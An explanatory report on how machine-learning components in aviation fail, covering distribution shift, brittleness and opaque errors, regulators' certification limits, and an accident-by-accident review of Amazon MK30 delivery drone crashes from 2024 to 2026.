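# How AI systems fail in aviation

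## AI in aviation and three ways it fails

Artificial intelligence (AI) in aviation ranges from programs that forecast congestion for air traffic managers to software that steers delivery drones. Most of it relies on machine learning. Engineers collect examples, such as thousands of runway photographs with the runway edges labeled, and run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model until its outputs match the labels. The model is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. A *learned component* is a part of a system that engineers build this way. *Conventional automation*, such as an ordinary autopilot, follows rules that its designers wrote.

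According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers must connect each software function to a written requirement and show by testing that the software meets it, even with broken equipment or bad sensor data. A neural network has no list of functions to trace, and its behaviour depends on the training data as much as on the code. High average accuracy does not show how it will behave in rare weather or after an unusual equipment failure.

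Learned components fail in three characteristic ways. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tuned on and the conditions it meets in use. *Brittleness* is a large loss of performance after a small change in the input or the situation. An *opaque error* is a wrong output that shows no sign of being wrong and whose cause nobody can identify from the system's design. Sensors, procedures and ordinary code also fail, so when an aircraft with AI on board has an accident, the AI did not necessarily cause it.

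### Where aviation uses AI in late 2026

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) listed the fields where developers are trying AI: assistance to aircrews and air traffic controllers, support for flight operations, drones, predictive maintenance and the analysis of safety data. The agency expects near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic". It sorts AI systems into levels by the relation between machine and person. Level 0 systems process information without any link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, who decides and acts. Level 2 systems can act by themselves while a person oversees them and can override them. Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

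On the ground, AI already advises people at national scale. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported in November that SMART, a planning tool of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), now covers all 22 of the country's en route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic. SMART recommends routes and departure times. According to *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* (Davis), it uses predictive machine learning and no generative AI, and specialists review each recommendation before it goes to controllers. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes two less visible ground uses, automatic visual inspection for damage and the transcription of controllers' spoken instructions.

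AI in the cockpit is mostly still at the demonstration stage. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes a system from the Spanish firm Kairós Aeroespacial that organises information for a crew and compares their options; the firm stresses that the pilot decides. Military programmes have progressed to flight tests. AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026) reports that Dassault flew two AI cockpit algorithms on a Rafale to prepare for a version of the fighter planned for the 2030s. Delivery drones have the most autonomy, since they fly their routes with no pilot on board, and some have crashed in tests and in commercial service.

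Regulators restrict the use of learned components in passenger aircraft. Aviation engineers grade each item of software or hardware by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) and level B (hazardous) down to level E (no effect on safety). In the second issue of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024, EASA wrote that it would initially accept no learned component with items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, where the algorithm gets data without the correct answers attached, it would accept only level D. The agency explained that it had little operational experience with its own guidance, and that for the highest levels nobody yet had an agreed way to show that a component meets some of the harder objectives. These limits exclude a neural network with sole command of an airliner's elevators but could allow one that helps a crew compare diversion airports.

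Some accounts describe a wider ban. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, a study based on interviews with ten specialists, state that Europe and the United States restrict AI to systems that are not safety-critical and permit no machine learning during flight. EASA's restriction on safety-critical systems is narrower, because it leaves room for AI at level C, where a failure still matters to safety. The agency was also working on approvals. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said certification of an AI-based traffic detection system might come early in 2026. The claim about learning during flight describes engineers' practice of freezing a network before it flies. Bello and colleagues note that any later change reopens the whole qualification process.

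European rules specific to AI were still at the proposal stage in September 2026. EASA published its first draft in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and AVweb found that the agency had not yet replied to public comments on it. In June, EASA (2026) released a further draft of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Some of the operations the paper discusses would have no human user present.

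### Two failures without machine learning

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes did not involve AI, though they often come up in discussions of AI in aviation. Boeing had added a function to the flight controls, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, if the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down, and it could do so repeatedly. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS activated as designed, and 346 people died. The crashes raise questions that also apply to learned components: how many sources feed the component, how much authority its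 output has, and whether the crew can see what it is doing and stop it. Hayes and Skogstad draw a further lesson about what happens when people underestimate the scale of a change and review it too lightly.

On 28 August 2023 the software that processes flight plans for NATS, the main UK air traffic service, stopped working. It had received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris whose route contained two waypoints named DVL, one in North Dakota and one at Deauville in France. While extracting the UK portion of the route, the program matched the wrong DVL, arrived at an impossible path and shut itself down. The backup ran the same code on the same plan and shut down as well. Staff had to enter plans by hand, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. The failure shows that hand-written code can be brittle, and that a backup can't protect against a fault it shares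 with the main system. The software did stop without sending controllers a false route, which learned components often fail to do. Engineers needed hours to find the cause, but they could trace it to a specific piece of logic.

### Distribution shift

Test results for a learned component hold for inputs like the ones in the test. To say precisely what "like" means, write x for an input, such as a camera image, and y for the correct answer, such as "runway" or "no runway". The training examples follow some joint probability distribution p(x, y), which splits in two ways:

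p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines three kinds of shift by which of four terms changes. The term p(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, p(y) is how often each answer is the correct one, p(y|x) is which answer is correct for a given input, and p(x|y) is what the inputs look like for a given answer.

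In a **covariate shift**, the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, engineers train a runway detector on daylight images, and an operator uses it at night. The images look different, but the same things count as runways. Darkness and bad weather are the obvious causes. Hodge and colleagues also list a blurred camera, a worn sensor mount that vibrates, a temperature module that works in Celsius where the system expects Fahrenheit, and use in places the designers never intended. This list is broad enough that, if MCAS had been a neural network, its false sensor reading would have counted as a covariate shift, and a plain hardware fault would have been recorded as an AI failure.

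A **label shift** is a change in how often each class occurs, p(y), while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a traffic detector raises an alarm on 99% of the images that contain another aircraft and on 1% of the images that contain none. In busy airspace, where one image in ten contains an aircraft, about 92% of its alarms are correct. In nearly empty airspace, where one image in a thousand contains an aircraft, about 9% of its alarms are correct. The detector has not changed, but a pilot who has learned to trust it will now mostly be reacting to false alarms. In the extreme case, a new class appears, such as small drones in airspace that had none when the engineers gathered their data.

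In **concept shift**, p(x) stays the same but p(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. A rule change can cause this overnight. Until January 2002, airliners cruising at about 35,000 feet over most of Europe had to keep 2,000 feet apart vertically; since then, 1,000 feet has been enough for suitably equipped aircraft. A conflict-warning tool fitted to the older records would flag two such aircraft flying 1,000 feet apart, even though this is now legal. In practice, the kinds of shift rarely stay separate for long. Once controllers start to use the extra flight levels, the traffic pattern p(x) changes too.

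Almost all recorded flights are normal, so an abnormal event is a shift from nearly every aviation data set. One specialist interviewed by Hayes and Skogstad could not tell how an AI system would help in such an event, having "never seen one itself". Large networks can memorise single examples, contrary to another specialist's claim that machine learning turns everything into general rules and cannot retain special cases. The more defensible worry is that a handful of emergencies among millions of routine flights has little weight in training and leaves too few cases for a meaningful test. A third interviewee pointed out that much of what matters in an emergency never reaches a sensor, and recording more data would not fix that.

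### Brittleness and opaque errors

Brittleness concerns how a component behaves around a single input, whereas distribution shift concerns a whole population of inputs. Let f(x) be the component's output, τ the largest error that is still safe, and ε a change too small to alter the correct answer y. The component is brittle at x if its error there is within τ but its error at some input x′ within ε of x exceeds τ. For example, a component that locates the runway edge would be brittle if a smudge on the camera lens moved its estimate by ten metres.

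That definition depends on how one measures the distance between x and x′. Slightly brightening a whole image changes every pixel but makes no difference to a pilot, while changing a few dozen pixels can erase a distant aircraft. Anyone who calls a system brittle should therefore report the distance measure along with the result. Brittleness can also occur without a shift away from the training data. One component may degrade gradually as conditions move away from its training data, while another may fail abruptly on a familiar kind of input because training left a gap in what the model learned.

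An error is opaque if it meets two conditions. The first is that it is silent, meaning the output is wrong but lies in the normal range, triggers no alarm and carries no low confidence score. Many networks give each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and one method that Hodge and colleagues review treats a low top score as a sign of unfamiliar input. This method helps only if the score falls when the network is wrong.

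The other part is that nobody can trace the error to its origin in the design. EASA asks for explainability, which it defines as understandable, reliable and relevant information, at the right level of detail and in time, on how an application produces its results. It lists safety investigators among the people who need this, along with developers, certifiers, and the crews and controllers who use the system. One specialist interviewed by Hayes and Skogstad thought it "almost impossible to backtrack" after an AI failure. Investigators can do somewhat better with a frozen network. If the aircraft recorded the inputs, they can feed them in again, reproduce the output, and alter the image piece by piece to learn which part of it mattered. But they usually cannot identify the requirement or line of code that was wrong, whereas engineers could after the UK failure.

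A hypothetical landing shows how the three categories can overlap. A camera system trained almost entirely on dry runways estimates how far an aircraft is to the left or right of the runway centreline. One evening the runway is wet, and the low sun lays a bright streak along it. These conditions change the images but not the correct answers, which makes this a covariate shift. For most of the approach the estimate stays within a metre of the truth. Then the aircraft drifts half a metre sideways, the streak lines up with the painted edge, and the estimate jumps by eight metres. This large jump after a small movement is an example of brittleness. The error is also opaque, because eight metres is an unremarkable value on a wide runway, the confidence score stays high, and no written rule accounts for the jump. Possible remedies are more images of wet runways for the covariate shift, tests that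 move the aircraft in small steps for the brittleness, and a comparison with satellite navigation for the opacity. A team that only gathered more images might never find the jump.

### Limits, loops and safeguards

The *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions (weather, light, place, traffic) in which a system is meant to work. EASA uses the term only for the learned component, which needs a finer description, and uses "operational domain" for the system around it. Engineers use the finer description to choose training data and to check incoming data once the system is in service. An input inside the domain can still be unfamiliar to the model. Hodge and colleagues draw the domain as a region and what the model has properly learned as a smaller region within it, with gaps. For a detector meant for paved runways, a grass strip is outside the domain, while a paved runway under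 patchy snow is inside it but may be so rare in the training images that the model never learned it.

A test runs in a *closed loop* when the system's outputs move the aircraft and so change its next inputs. In an open-loop test, engineers play back recorded images and score each output by itself. Open-loop scores can overstate or understate how much an error matters in flight. A single bad estimate may do no harm, because a good one follows a tenth of a second later and corrects the course. It may also carry the aircraft to a position that no training image shows, where the next estimate is worse. Recorded images also cannot reveal a shift in which the view stays the same but the aircraft responds differently to a command, for example because of a heavier load or a slippery surface.

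A *runtime monitor* is a separate check that watches a system in use and rejects its output or triggers a fallback. Many monitors rely on *out-of-distribution detection*, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data. Some detectors reuse the learned model's internal features, which saves computing but makes the check depend on the model it is checking. Others run outside the model and work independently of it. Hodge and colleagues want the requirement to state a false alarm rate at a given detection rate. The false alarm rate has to be low, because even 1% per image means six false alarms a minute on a camera that takes ten images a second. An alarm also needs a safe fallback to be useful, and one is easier to find at 500 metres than just above the runway.

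*Common-cause failure* means that one cause makes several supposedly separate aircraft, sensors or safeguards fail. If two independent units each fail once in a thousand flights, both fail together once in a million. If the same input defeats both, they fail together once in a thousand flights, and the second unit adds no protection. The UK flight-plan system ran the same program on both of its computers. Two copies of a neural network also fail on the same inputs, and two different networks trained on the same images may fail together almost as often. In a fleet, the same weather can make every drone with the same software fail at once.

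### Three questions for an alleged AI failure

Three questions, asked in order, separate a failure of AI from a failure that merely happened near it.

1. **Was a learned component involved?** Design documents or an investigator's report can settle this; a company's description of its product as "AI" cannot. For MCAS and the UK flight-plan software the answer is no, and the inquiry into AI ends there. Where the manufacturer has not disclosed how its software works, the answer is "unknown".
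2. **Did its output cause the harm?** Suppose the component had given the correct output and everything else had stayed as it was. If the aircraft would still have crashed, the cause lies elsewhere. In a simulation or a laboratory test, the failure that the experimenters measured takes the place of the harm.
3. **Which category fits?** Distribution shift requires evidence that the conditions differed from the training data, brittleness requires a nearby input that the component handled correctly, and an opaque error requires both the lack of any warning and the lack of a traceable cause. More than one may fit. Sometimes none does, for instance when the engineers specified the wrong task and the network performed it well.

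An accident in which a broken sensor feeds a neural network passes all three questions, since the network's output did the damage and the input was unlike its training data. But the accident began with the sensor. An accurate account lists the hardware fault first and the shift in input data second, because a new sensor, or a second one to compare it with, might have prevented the accident without any change to the network.

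## Delivery drone crashes in test and commercial service

Amazon's MK30 has the best-documented crash record of any delivery drone. Between September 2024 and November 2026, at least eleven MK30s crashed, hit something or came down in the wrong place, at first on a test range in Oregon and later around customers' homes. Amazon and the authorities reported no injuries in the commercial accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents, has formally determined the *probable cause* of some of the test crashes. Most explanations of the commercial accidents so far come from Amazon.

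### How the MK30 senses height and obstacles

The MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers, then flies forward on its wings at about 70 miles per hour. According to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, it weighs 83 pounds at take-off, including up to 5 pounds of cargo. At the customer's address, it descends to a hover about 13 feet above the ground, releases the package and climbs away. Staff monitor the flights on screens, but the drone takes off, navigates and lands by itself.

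The drone uses GPS to find the drop point. It has relied on lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their echoes, to measure its height above the ground. If an echo takes t seconds, the surface is c·t/2 away, where c is the speed of light. At a height of 217 feet (66 metres), an echo from the ground takes about 440 nanoseconds. An echo after 7 nanoseconds means something is about one metre from the sensor, normally because the drone has almost landed.

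LBC's *Amazon takes major step towards UK expansion of drone delivery service* reported in November 2026 that the MK30 drone uses machine-learning models to monitor its surroundings throughout each flight and to recognise aircraft, people, animals and physical obstacles. During descent, its systems should also find and avoid clotheslines and trampolines, which a satellite map would not show. LBC's *Amazon ‘on precipice’ of expanding drone deliveries after limited UK launch* reported that, before take-off, the company also combines digital maps with AI systems to identify possible drop zones at an address, and the customer chooses one.

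It is unclear from these descriptions how much control a detection has over the flight path, or how much of the obstacle avoidance is learned rather than written as rules applied to distance measurements. Both matter after a collision, because the cause could be a network that missed a cable, which is a failure of a learned component, or a rule that ignored a correctly detected cable, which is an ordinary software fault.

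Amazon's MK30 drone can make what the company calls a safe contingent landing. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the drone does this when it meets unexpected weather, an obstacle or other air traffic, or when several systems fail. It switches to vertical flight, scans its surroundings for a clear spot and lands there. If it uses the same detectors for this scan as for avoiding obstacles in flight, a blind spot in them would make both obstacle avoidance and the contingent landing less reliable.

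### Two drones that shut off their motors in the air

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones fell from the air at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report available in Claims Journal, gives the fullest account of the crashes and draws on NTSB documents.

1. Amazon updated the drones' software. According to DroneDJ (2025), the update made the lidar more sensitive.
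2. The drones flew through light rain. A lidar that accepts fainter echoes is more likely to accept one from a raindrop just below it, and so to report a very short distance.
3. The software interpreted the false reading as a landing.
4. It then cut power to all six propellers, as it would after a real landing.
5. The first drone had dropped its package at a dummy house and returned to its landing pad. It fell from 217 feet. Four minutes later the second drone shut down its motors at 183 feet.

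RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. That statement does not mention rain or lidar. FLYING reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day.

Both accounts could be true. In its report on a later crash at Pendleton, the NTSB used weather data from an airport station one nautical mile away, recorded 20 minutes after the accident. If it did the same in December, a light shower over the range could have gone unrecorded. The software update and the false height are well established. Rain is the likely trigger, but the only evidence for it is the documents that Bloomberg saw.

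Light rain should not have been a problem for this aircraft. David Carbon, the head of Amazon's drone division Prime Air, told reporters in September 2026 that the company had designed it for light rain, light snow and gusts of up to 28 miles per hour. Amazon says that trials at Pendleton push the aircraft to its limits, so not every test crash should be read as a warning about commercial flights. But these two drones failed in the same way, four minutes apart, during routine landings.

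As in the 737 MAX crashes, a false reading from one type of sensor was enough to trigger a drastic action, which the software carried out correctly. Shutting off the propellers makes sense on the ground, where they could injure someone, but it cannot be undone at 200 feet, so the software should have required better evidence first.

### The missing touch switches

The previous model, the MK27, had two squat switches as well as lidar. These are metal prongs under the body that push in when the drone touches the ground. One of Bloomberg's sources said the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, and three people familiar with the matter said the crashes might not have happened with them.

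Bloomberg could not establish why Amazon removed them. Engineers often cut parts that seem redundant to save money and weight. One source suggested the reason was a change in delivery method. Amazon had designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, while the MK30 drops packages from the air.

Amazon called the report misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was "irresponsible" to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than the older drones.

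Bloomberg's sources have the better argument about these two crashes. Nothing presses on the prongs of a drone at 217 feet, so both switches would have indicated that it was still flying, and the vote would have gone two to one against the lidar. Amazon is right that this doesn't make the MK27 the safer aircraft overall, since switches can fail too and the two models differ in many other ways.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a vote can help. Suppose that the lidar falsely indicates a landing on a given flight with probability L = 0.01, and each switch does so with probability S = 0.0001. Suppose also that the three sensors err independently. The vote goes wrong if the lidar and exactly one switch err, or if both switches err:

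P = 2 · L · S · (1 − S) + S² ≈ 0.000002

That is about 2 flights in a million, compared with 1 in 100 for the lidar alone. The switches reduce the risk by a factor of about 5,000, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the lidar and one switch failing on the same flight.

The calculation assumes that the three sensors fail independently, but they may not. If mud always jams both prongs together, the two switches fail at once and can outvote a correct lidar. The vote then goes wrong once in 10,000 flights, about 50 times as often as it would if the sensors failed independently. A fault in the voting program could also give a wrong result even when all three sensors are correct.

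Adding more of the same sensor helps least, because rain that causes an error in one lidar will probably cause the same error in the others. If three lidars were each wrong once in 100 flights and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong about 3 times in 10,000 flights. If rain always affected all three, the vote would be wrong once in 100 flights, the same rate as a single lidar.

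Switches work well alongside lidar because rain does not press them in. Even if heavy rain made the lidar wrong every time, the vote in this example would fail only when one of the switches also erred, about 2 times in 10,000.

Amazon paused its commercial service in January 2025. Daleo, a reporter for FLYING, linked the pause to a software upgrade after the test crashes. Amazon said the crashes were not the "primary reason" and pointed to dust around its Phoenix-area base, which could in "extremely rare cases" cause wrong altitude readings. Dust and raindrops can both reflect laser light close to the sensor, so the crashes and the dust problem may have had the same cause. The FAA approved changes to the drone's altitude sensing on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. Kudrna said that the MK30 now combines several sensor inputs, so one wrong lidar reading can no longer cause an accident.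 She declined to explain how, and outsiders cannot judge whether the sensors would fail together without knowing which ones Amazon combined.

### A cart, another drone and an unplanned climb

During the pause, Amazon tested the safe contingent landing at Pendleton, and on 21 February 2025 the test ended in another crash. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, staff put a cart in the delivery area as an obstacle. While the MK30 hovered there after a delivery, an employee deliberately flew another drone above it. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended as intended, but it struck the cart on the way down and came to rest on the ground nearby. It then took off again, although the test plan included no command to do so, began to oscillate and hit the ground, damaging its fuselage and upper wing struts.

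The probable cause was the drone's "failure to maintain clearance from an obstacle", which led to a loss of control. Amazon reported no mechanical fault before the accident. The sky was clear, with ten miles of visibility and a wind of 6 knots, so the weather does not explain the crash.

This finding describes the collision but does not explain it. The MK30 may have failed to detect the cart. It may have detected the cart but given priority to avoiding the aircraft above, because a written rule ranked a mid-air collision as the greater danger. Or it may have chosen a clear spot beside the cart and missed that spot by a metre. A missed detection would point to a learned component if the detector was learned. The other two would be faults in planning or flight control.

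The test exposed a weakness that separate tests of the same abilities could have missed. A drone might successfully avoid another aircraft in one trial and land beside a cart in another. At Pendleton, the first manoeuvre created the conditions for the second, at low height and with little time. Problems of this kind appear only in closed-loop testing.

The second take-off is harder to explain. The February drone may have flown off again because its software had not registered that it had landed, the opposite of the December error, in which the software registered a landing that had not happened. The NTSB's report does not address this possibility, and a bent part or a disturbed position estimate after the collision might also have caused the take-off.

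Other tests at Pendleton went wrong for more ordinary reasons. In September 2024, according to FLYING, two drones collided while Amazon was testing how they respond to an engine failure. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993* describes a drone at the same airport that had dropped a practice package and was climbing when it detected a low battery. It began an urgent landing, but too late to reach the ground on the remaining charge, and it lost power and crashed.

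### Two drones and one crane

The MK30's first serious accident in commercial service happened on 1 October 2025 in Tolleson, Arizona, when two drones flew into the same construction crane. This timeline comes from the NTSB's narratives for both aircraft, reproduced in Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025).

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
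| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site 1.25 miles from Amazon's depot |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and sees no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the depot |
| 09:49:03 | Its data end at about 200 feet above the ground, 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the depot |
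| 09:58:04 | It begins to descend from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 feet, 160 feet east of the crane |

The crew's scan was accurate when they made it but out of date half an hour later, and the next was not due until about midday. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet, and the drones' planned route was at about 200 feet. He estimated that the impacts were lower, between 150 and 165 feet. The NTSB does not reconcile that estimate with the first drone's recorded height in its narratives.

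Amazon completed an internal review within a day. Its spokesperson Terrence Clark said the company was "confident that there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology" (Fox Business, *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*). Amazon added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes and resumed deliveries in Arizona two days after the collision.

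This statement is hard to reconcile with Amazon's later claim that the MK30 watches for obstacles throughout each flight. According to NTSB Reports, an independent search site for investigation records, the weather was clear and calm, with ten miles of visibility. If the drones were supposed to detect a crane in their path, they failed twice in nine minutes. Detecting this crane may not have been easy, because it carried an open lattice extension of thin bars, and a drone at 67 miles per hour covers 300 feet in about three seconds.

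If the drones were not supposed to detect a crane at cruising height, they worked as intended, and safety on the route depended on two rooftop scans a day. Amazon's statement makes sense only on this reading, which also fits the remedy Amazon chose. The weakness would then be the scanning procedure, which left hours between checks in an area where a crane can go up in half an hour. The claim about continuous monitoring dates from November 2026, so the 2025 software may also have done less.

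The two strikes had a common cause, regardless of what the drones could detect. Both drones flew the same route after the same outdated scan, so after the first hit the crane, a second drone on that route was likely to hit it too.

The second drone was still at the depot when the first one crashed, and it left 7 minutes and 22 seconds after the first drone's data ended. A rule that stops all departures on a route when a drone on it disappears would have prevented the second strike without better sensors. The NTSB's narratives do not explain why the second flight went ahead. At Pendleton, the two crashes had been only four minutes apart.

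The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, told the FAA that two crashes into the same obstacle suggested that "a systemic problem exists that must be examined and addressed". The NTSB opened a Class 3 investigation, which looks for underlying safety issues, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The agency has not yet published a conclusion, and NTSB Reports still lists the first drone's record as a factual report, without a probable cause.

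### A gutter in Texas and a driveway in England

In early February 2026, an MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, and broke apart on the ground. MyJoyOnline's *'We had people come just to see it'* reports Carbon's explanation that the drone lost its GPS signal during a delivery, drifted slightly and clipped the building's gutter as it left. Amazon has since stopped deliveries to apartments of that type.

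A loss of satellite signal is plausible there, because tall walls block some satellites and reflect the signals of others. But it would explain only why the drone was in the wrong place, not why its obstacle sensors failed to keep it off the wall. High speed was probably not the reason. Ryan reports in *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* that a resident who filmed the accident saw the drone move slowly towards the building before pieces fell.

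Carbon has said that the MK30 has "no single points of failure" and that Amazon never loses control of it. If the loss of GPS was enough to cause the collision, GPS was a single point of failure on that flight; otherwise, a second safeguard also failed, and Carbon's account does not mention one. The OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026) classes the crash as an AI incident because the drone delivers autonomously, but that does not establish whether a learned component failed.

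The only known accident outside the United States happened in July 2026 in Darlington, in the north of England, where Amazon was running a trial service. UKNIP's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes Onto Driveway During Delivery in Darlington* reports that the drone came down on a driveway at about 10:30 a.m. A neighbour heard the crash and found the propellers still turning. He understood that the drone had also hit the homeowner's van. According to Amazon's early assessment, an object sticking up above the roof of a moving vehicle touched the drone during the delivery, and the drone "responded as designed".

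If Amazon is right, the obstacle moved into the drone. In Britain, the drones drop packages from about 12 feet, and a pole or ladder on a van can reach that height. To avoid a collision, the drone would have had to notice an unusual object, predict its path and climb or move aside within a second or two. A detector that recognises vans might still miss what is on top of them. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the British counterpart of the NTSB, has opened a formal investigation, whose findings would not depend on Amazon's assessment.

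### Why thin cables recur

Two of the accidents at homes involved overhead cables, and both happened as the drone climbed away after a delivery. The first was in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, less than two weeks after Amazon began flying there. According to The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*, an internet cable caught one of the six propellers, the motors shut down and the drone came down under control. An Amazon spokesperson said "This was not a crash" because the drone had made a safe contingent landing. The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB did not.

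On 20 November 2026, an MK30 delivered shampoo to a house in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. As it rose from the garden, it hit a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and crashed onto the garage next door. The customer, Jim Brennan, saw that it was about to hit the cable, and Mint quotes him: "It's going to come up under that wire. And it did." According to a preliminary FAA notice, the drone became entangled in power lines. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reported that the FAA had opened an investigation, and the NTSB is also investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

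The drones in Waco and Huntington Woods both failed to avoid a cable. After hitting it, the Waco drone made what Amazon described as a safe landing, but the same kind of contact left the Huntington Woods drone out of control.

Cables are difficult to detect because they can cover very few pixels in an image. Suppose a cable is 1 centimetre thick and a camera spreads a 90-degree view over 2,000 pixels (illustrative figures, not the MK30's). At 10 metres, the cable is little more than one pixel wide. Many vision systems shrink each image before passing it to a neural network, and halving the image would leave the cable narrower than a pixel. At 3 metres, the cable is about four pixels wide and much easier to detect, but a drone climbing towards it at 3 metres per second would reach it in one second.

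Lidar and stereo cameras can also have trouble with thin cables. If a scanning lidar sends out beams 0.2 degrees apart, the gaps between them are about 3.5 centimetres at 10 metres, and a thin cable can lie in a gap. A pair of cameras measures distance by matching the same point in both images. A cable that runs parallel to the line between the cameras looks the same along its whole length, so it has no distinct point to match.

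Maps do not help much either. Amazon acknowledges in its description of the MK30 that a satellite map can miss things as small as a clothesline. An overhead cable is about as thin, and seen from above, its contrast with the background may change as it crosses a roof, a lawn and a tree. Unless Amazon has another record of the cables at an address, it has to rely on the drone to detect them on arrival.

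The timing of both accidents is another clue. Richman, in *Amazon Drone Delivers Shampoo, Then Crashes Onto a Neighbor’s Garage in Michigan*, cites an FAA assessment that says the MK30 drops its package and then climbs straight up. If the drone had also come straight down, it would be climbing through air it had just passed through safely. To hit a cable on the way up, it must have come down at an angle or shifted sideways while hovering, unless the wind moved the cable. The drone's wingspan is about five and a half feet, so a shift of only a metre or so is enough to take it out of line with a narrow gap.

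The direction in which a drone's sensors point may also matter. A drone must avoid people, trampolines and other obstacles below it as it descends, and obstacles above it as it climbs. A drone with good detection below it and poor detection above it would avoid clotheslines and still hit overhead cables. This would fit both accidents, but no investigator has confirmed it, and two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

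After the Huntington Woods crash, Brennan said his home was no longer on the list for drone deliveries. Amazon had responded similarly in Richardson, where it stopped serving a type of building, and in Tolleson, where it added inspections by people. These measures narrow the operational design domain or add a human check before the detector. They can work well, and are much faster than retraining a network. But Amazon can remove an address only after someone has recognised the hazard there, and in Huntington Woods that happened only after the crash.

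### Lighter aircraft and other ways to deliver

Amazon's main competitors in the United States, Wing and Zipline, fly much lighter drones. DroneXL lists Wing's aircraft at about 10 pounds and Zipline's Platform 2 at 30 to 40 pounds, and reports that both companies design their aircraft to break apart on impact. Without air resistance, an 83-pound drone that falls from 200 feet hits the ground with about 22 kilojoules of energy, and a 10-pound drone with less than 3.

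DroneXL argues that the crashes in Tolleson and Richardson "are not pure software bugs" but follow from flying such a heavy aircraft over suburbs. The drone's weight does increase the damage a crash can do, but a lighter drone flying the same route after the same outdated scan could also have hit the crane.

The delivery method has more effect on the chance of hitting a cable. Zipline's Platform 2 stays well above the rooftops and lowers the package on a tether, so its propellers never come near the cables in a garden, though the tether still has to pass them. A low hover like the MK30's exposes the whole aircraft to cables, gutters and vans on the way down and again on the way up.

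### Which of these were failures of AI?

The table applies the three questions from the first section to each accident.

| Accident | Learned component involved? | Did its output cause the harm? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendleton, September 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pendleton, December 2024 | No sign of one | No; a false height reading after a software update did | None |
| Pendleton, February 2025 | Possibly, in detecting the other drone and the cart | Unknown | Unknown |
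| Tolleson, October 2025 | Unknown at cruising height | Unknown; an outdated scan contributed | Unknown |
| Waco, November 2025 | Probably, in obstacle detection | Unknown | Unknown |
| Richardson, February 2026 | Probably, in obstacle detection | Unknown; Amazon cites the loss of GPS | Unknown |
| Darlington, July 2026 | Probably, in obstacle detection | Unknown; Amazon cites an object on a vehicle | Unknown |
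| Huntington Woods, November 2026 | Probably, in obstacle detection | Unknown | Unknown |

"Probably" is based on Amazon's description of the MK30, not on an investigator's finding. The December crashes are the ones that most clearly were not AI failures. A laser that measures distance and a rule that stops the motors after landing need no machine learning, and nothing in the NTSB's finding suggests that Amazon used any there. The error was also not opaque in this report's sense, since the NTSB traced it to a particular software update. The crashes do resemble a distribution shift, because the sensor's new tuning apparently did not suit the rain.

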